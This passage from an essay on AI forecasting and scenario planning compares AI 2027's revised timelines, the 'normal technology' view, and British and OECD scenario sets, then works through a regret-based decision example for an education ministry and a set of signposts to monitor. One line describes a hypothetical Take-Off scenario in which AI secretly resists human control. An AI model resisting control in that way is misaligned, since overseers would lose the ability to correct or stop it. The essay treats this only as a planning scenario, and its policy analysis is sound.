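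Many readers took the title to mean that the team thought superintelligence would probably exist by 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be well before the median. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 12 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 8 percent in 2030 and 6 percent in 2031. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the total first passes 50 percent.

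The detail made the story easy to check. The AI Futures Project published its own assessment in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Company valuation of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

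Overall, the team found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. The coding score, which started at 72 percent, rose only about a fifth as much as predicted.

The 65 percent depends on how the team combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged within categories first. A plain average of the 15 gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The category with the lowest score was how much AI speeds up AI research. According to a reply on the website Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up, and much less because the speed-up had grown slowly.

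The AI Futures Project also used the grade to adjust its dates. From April 2025, when the scenario appeared, to the start of 2027 is 21 months. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take 32 months, which moves the start of the explosion to late 2027 and its end to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team put the explosion between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

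Within a year the dates had moved back again. The team's forecasts use slightly different milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

| Forecast made in 2026 | Milestone | Expected date |
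|---|---|---|
| February | Fully automated coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| First-quarter update | Automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August | Superhuman AI researcher | even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher | probably during 2027 (whole team) |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder forward from late 2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they added programmers' productivity and company revenue to their evidence. They had previously relied on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and nobody knows how long those tasks would have to be for AI to replace a programmer.

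The large change in November came mainly from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the team had given this less than a 4 percent chance even in its most aggressive forecast. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.

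Lifland and colleagues estimate their dates with several methods. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028, and the team's full model, adjusted to match METR's figure, gives February 2027. Most of these methods use METR's figure or information from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. The team also writes that it published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though it doubts that any would overturn the conclusion.

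The team deserves credit for these revisions, because its members compared their forecasts with what happened and changed their minds in public. But in February 2026 Kokotajlo expected coding to be fully automated in 2029, and by November he expected research, a harder milestone, to be fully automated in 2027. A ministry that had followed these forecasts, closing its office courses in April 2025, reopening them in February 2026 and closing them again in November, would have served its students badly.

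### *AI as Normal Technology*

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

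The essay presents one outcome as the median but gives no probabilities, which planners need. Half of the possibilities are more extreme than the median in one direction, and the essay gives no numbers for how much more extreme. Two people could agree on the median while one gives a singularity within ten years a 1 percent chance and the other gives it 30 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that don't depend entirely on the median being right. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself and favour resilience, which means helping society withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. They oppose drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence, because they think such measures would do serious harm if AI is a normal technology.

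The two camps agree on more than their names suggest. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written by members of both, reports that they expected AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Both also expected existing benchmarks to be nearly exhausted by 2028, and AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. High benchmark scores therefore can't show which camp is right, because both predicted them.

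### Official scenario sets

Governments and international bodies usually publish several scenarios at once. The newest large set is *AI Scenarios 2030*, which Britain's Government Office for Science published in June 2026. For the original version in 2023, the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties that were important and hard to predict. It defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative.

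The 2026 version has six uncertainties: capability, access to AI models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. It assumes no new action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes.

Four months earlier, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The scenarios differ mainly in how capable AI becomes.

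| Progress by 2030 | OECD paper | British set |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Progress Stalls | none |
| Slows | Progress Slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continues | Progress Continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Speeds up greatly | Progress Accelerates | Take-Off |

The British set is more useful against technological determinism because it pairs similar technology with different societies. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most tasks a person could do remotely. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in Transformation Economy, many office workers lose their jobs and most of the profits go abroad.

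Take-Off is the British version of an intelligence explosion. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, compresses decades of discoveries into years and secretly resists human control. Unemployment rises above recession levels, but economic growth only reaches the rates of the post-war boom, far below the runaway growth in Roodman's model. Officials can therefore use the set to prepare for an explosion in AI research without assuming that economic growth will also be explosive.

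The two sets of scenarios disagree about how slow progress could be. Hobbs and colleagues, whose evidence ends in October 2025, considered it plausible that AI would plateau at about the level it had reached by then. The Government Office for Science assumes that AI will become substantially more capable than it was in 2026, even in its slowest scenarios. Progress during 2026 has ruled out a plateau at the 2025 level, although AI could still plateau at a higher one.

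Both sets may also be too narrow at the fast end. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI that can do all white-collar work has a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, at least a year earlier than in Take-Off. A plan that passed all five British tests could still fail for lack of time.

Other organisations have built similar sets of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five, from a new AI winter (a collapse of interest and investment) to an intelligence explosion. Its planners started with 25 parameters that could shape the course of AI. Shell and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, also begin by listing what drives the outcome.

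### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

Neither official set of scenarios includes probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues think the evidence is too uncertain, and the Government Office for Science says that estimating likelihoods is outside the scope of its work. Planners in Shell's tradition also avoid probabilities because managers tend to plan for the scenario rated most likely and forget the others.

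Climate scientists argued in 2001 over whether scenarios should have probabilities, after the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without saying which were more likely. Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that officials would then guess the probabilities themselves, with less knowledge than the experts. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic replied that emissions depend on human choices, and that nobody can rerun history like an experiment to estimate their probabilities.

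Later events supported Schneider's worry, as people treated a scenario as a forecast even though it had no stated probability. Many studies used a very high emissions path called RCP8.5 and described it as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this label was misleading, because the path had become increasingly implausible.

Planners also cannot avoid judging likelihood altogether. By leaving out a plateau, the British planners treated it as too unlikely to prepare for. They also write that AI systems will "likely" become more autonomous by 2030, which is a forecast. A reasonable compromise is to give rough probabilities to broad groups of futures, such as "progress speeds up greatly", and none to the detailed stories that illustrate them. Each story is very improbable, so planners would learn little from comparing their probabilities.

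How exact the probabilities need to be depends on the decision.

### One decision in three worlds

Fisher and Severini describe three worlds that differ in how fast innovations arrive compared with bottlenecks. In the stagnation world, bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, and each new idea takes more effort. In the steady-state world, innovations keep pace with bottlenecks. In the singularity world, innovations outrun bottlenecks because each one makes the next easier. The worlds are simplified types, and history could move from one to another. The steady state is best read as a range, since innovations and bottlenecks would rarely grow at exactly the same rate.

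The education ministry could choose among three plans. It could bet on a singularity by closing most office courses and spending the money on income support and training for manual work. It could ignore the possibility and construct the new buildings. Or it could build reversible capacity, which means renting rooms, hiring teachers on shorter contracts, preparing an income-support law and agreeing now on the signals that would trigger a larger change. The scores below are invented for illustration, with 10 the best.

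| Plan | Stagnation | Steady state | Singularity | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a singularity | 2 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Ignore it | 8 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Build reversible capacity | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's score and the best score available in the same world. If the ministry bets on a singularity and gets stagnation, it scores 2 when it could have scored 8, a regret of 6. If it ignores the possibility and a singularity comes, its regret is 9. Reversible capacity never scores more than 2 points below the best plan, so a ministry that wants to limit its largest regret would choose it without using any probabilities.

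A ministry that wants the best average result does need them. Let p be the probability of the singularity world, and suppose the other two are equally likely. The average scores are then:

- 3 + 6p for betting on a singularity
- 7.5 − 7.5p for ignoring it
- 6.5 + 0.5p for reversible capacity

Reversible capacity is better than both ignoring the possibility and making the bet when p is between 12.5 percent and about 64 percent. The ministry's choice is therefore the same whether forecasters put p at 20 percent or 60 percent. A smaller disagreement, between 5 and 20 percent, would affect the choice, because ignoring the possibility is better at 5 percent.

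The lower limit depends on the assumption about the other two worlds. If stagnation is the only alternative to a singularity, the lower limit rises to 22 percent. It falls to zero if the only alternative is a steady state, because reversible capacity then does as well as ignoring the possibility of a singularity in one world and better in the other. The upper limit stays between 60 and 67 percent.

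Scenarios therefore reduce the need for an exact forecast, but the ministry still has to judge whether p is nearer to 5, 30 or 80 percent. The result also depends on invented scores. The score of 7 for reversible capacity in a singularity may be too high, because the plan will do worse if events move too fast for the ministry to react in time.

| Score of reversible capacity in a singularity | Values of p at which it is the best plan |
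|---|---|
| 7 | 12.5% to 64% |
| 4 | 20% to 41% |
| 2 | none |

At a score of 2, all three plans tie when p is one third, and reversible capacity is never better than both of the others. The two camps may disagree mainly about this score. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor favour resembles reversible capacity. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause because they think AI research will be automated before anyone can make the resulting systems safe. In the singularity world, they would give a low score to a plan that waits for signals, so it would look bad to them even if everyone agreed on p.

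### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a way to examine far more than three futures. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes explain how computers can help when experts cannot agree on a model or on probabilities. Their method, called robust decision making, starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which that plan fails.

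Analysts list the uncertain quantities, the available actions and the results they care about. They then test a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. A statistical program looks for conditions that the failures have in common, and the planners revise the plan to deal with those conditions. Finally, they compare the remaining plans and ask how likely the dangerous conditions would have to be to justify the cost of guarding against them.

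RAND used the method with a water agency in southern California. The agency's existing plan failed mainly when rainfall declined, climate change reduced imported water, and less rain soaked into the aquifer. Officials who disagreed about climate forecasts could still discuss what to do if those conditions occurred together.

The table of scores for reversible capacity is a small example of the same approach. The plan fails if the ministry needs more time to react than the warning gives it. If changing the courses takes two years and the signal comes nine months before employers stop hiring, the trigger is useless, whatever the value of p. The ministry could prepare the new courses in advance to react faster, or choose an earlier signal.

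Robust decision making needs a computer model that connects actions to results. Water engineers have good models of reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of a society with superhuman AI. If a model omits the most important effect, running it a thousand times won't reveal that effect. For AI, the method is more useful for narrow decisions, such as how many training places to fund, than for questions about the fate of civilization.

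### Signposts for AI

A signpost is useful only if it is more likely to appear in some worlds than in others. Suppose the ministry starts with p at 12.5 percent, and a measurement has an 80 percent chance of appearing in the singularity world and a 20 percent chance in the others. If it appears, p rises to 36 percent. A second, independent signal of the same strength raises p to 70 percent, which is enough to justify the bet. A signal with an 80 percent chance of appearing in every world does not change p.

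The table gives four possible signposts. The thresholds are examples that a ministry could use as a starting point.

| Signpost | Recent value | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress due to AI itself | 1.7 times the earlier pace (November 2026) | 3 times, with no matching rise in chips |
| Research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete | 46% of those taking a person 2 to 4 hours (October 2026) | 80% of those taking a week |
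| Leading AI company's annualised revenue | about $20 billion (2025) | above $200 billion |
| Growth in US output per hour | 2.1% a year (third quarter of 2026) | above 4% for two years |

The signposts give different amounts of warning. Faster AI research would come early in an intelligence explosion, while productivity would rise only after businesses had reorganised. A ministry that waited for productivity to rise would rarely act on a false alarm but might act too late. It could start cheap preparations when the research signposts pass their thresholds and delay expensive, irreversible steps until revenue or productivity confirms the research signposts.

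*AI 2027* also contains numbers that observers can check at the end of 2026. AI Futures Project lists revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company, and AI software research going 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI. The last figure covers only software, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.7 in the table. If software accounts for half of all progress, as in Cotra's calculation, the overall pace would be only 1.45 times as fast, which helps explain how 1.7 can be ahead of the scenario.

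Another popular signpost is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete in about half of attempts. The Government Office for Science reports that METR's measurements rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Naam's comparison of these tests with companies' own work suggests that they greatly overstate what AI does in practice, so they are better evidence that AI is improving than of how capable it is.

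Scenario planning requires someone to keep monitoring the signposts. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) does this for companies and officials, using a framework with a 36-month horizon for weighing three projections of AI progress. AI is used to find relevant news, and human experts review the results.

### How scenarios can mislead planners

Planning with several scenarios can give officials an excuse to do nothing, because every plan looks bad in at least one scenario. Scenario writers also risk little, because their work is hard to prove wrong. For example, the Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of all five of its scenarios, and almost any outcome would fit that description.

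Triggers help only if the ministry decides beforehand who will measure them, on what date, and what will happen when they pass the threshold. A promise to "monitor developments" specifies none of these. The ministry must also spend money on reversible capacity now, because a draft law and tested courses have to exist before anyone can use them quickly.

Scenarios can also give a remote possibility too much weight. In an experiment before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely. A vivid account of machines seizing control may likewise make a minister think that outcome more likely.

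Looking only at the largest regret makes this worse, because the method ignores how likely each world is. If the singularity world had a probability of only 1 percent, reversible capacity would still have the smallest maximum regret, but its average score would be 6.5, compared with 7.4 for ignoring the possibility. The ministry would give up 0.9 points on average for protection it probably does not need. If it added any other imaginable disaster to the table, such as a pandemic that closes every college, the method would require it to protect against that too.

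A ministry can guard against this by asking how likely a scenario must be before it changes the decision. With the invented scores, the threshold is 12.5 percent, and anyone who wants the ministry to pay for reversible capacity should have to argue that a singularity is at least that likely during the years the plan covers. The period matters because a singularity in 2045 would justify little spending on courses that end in 2032, while one in 2028 would affect almost every student who enrols.

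Plans for AI also go out of date quickly. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, recommends a scenario for how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This is backcasting, in which planners choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Four months later, much the same team expected AI research to be fully automated during 2027. On that forecast, steps that the plan could spread over several years would have to start within months.
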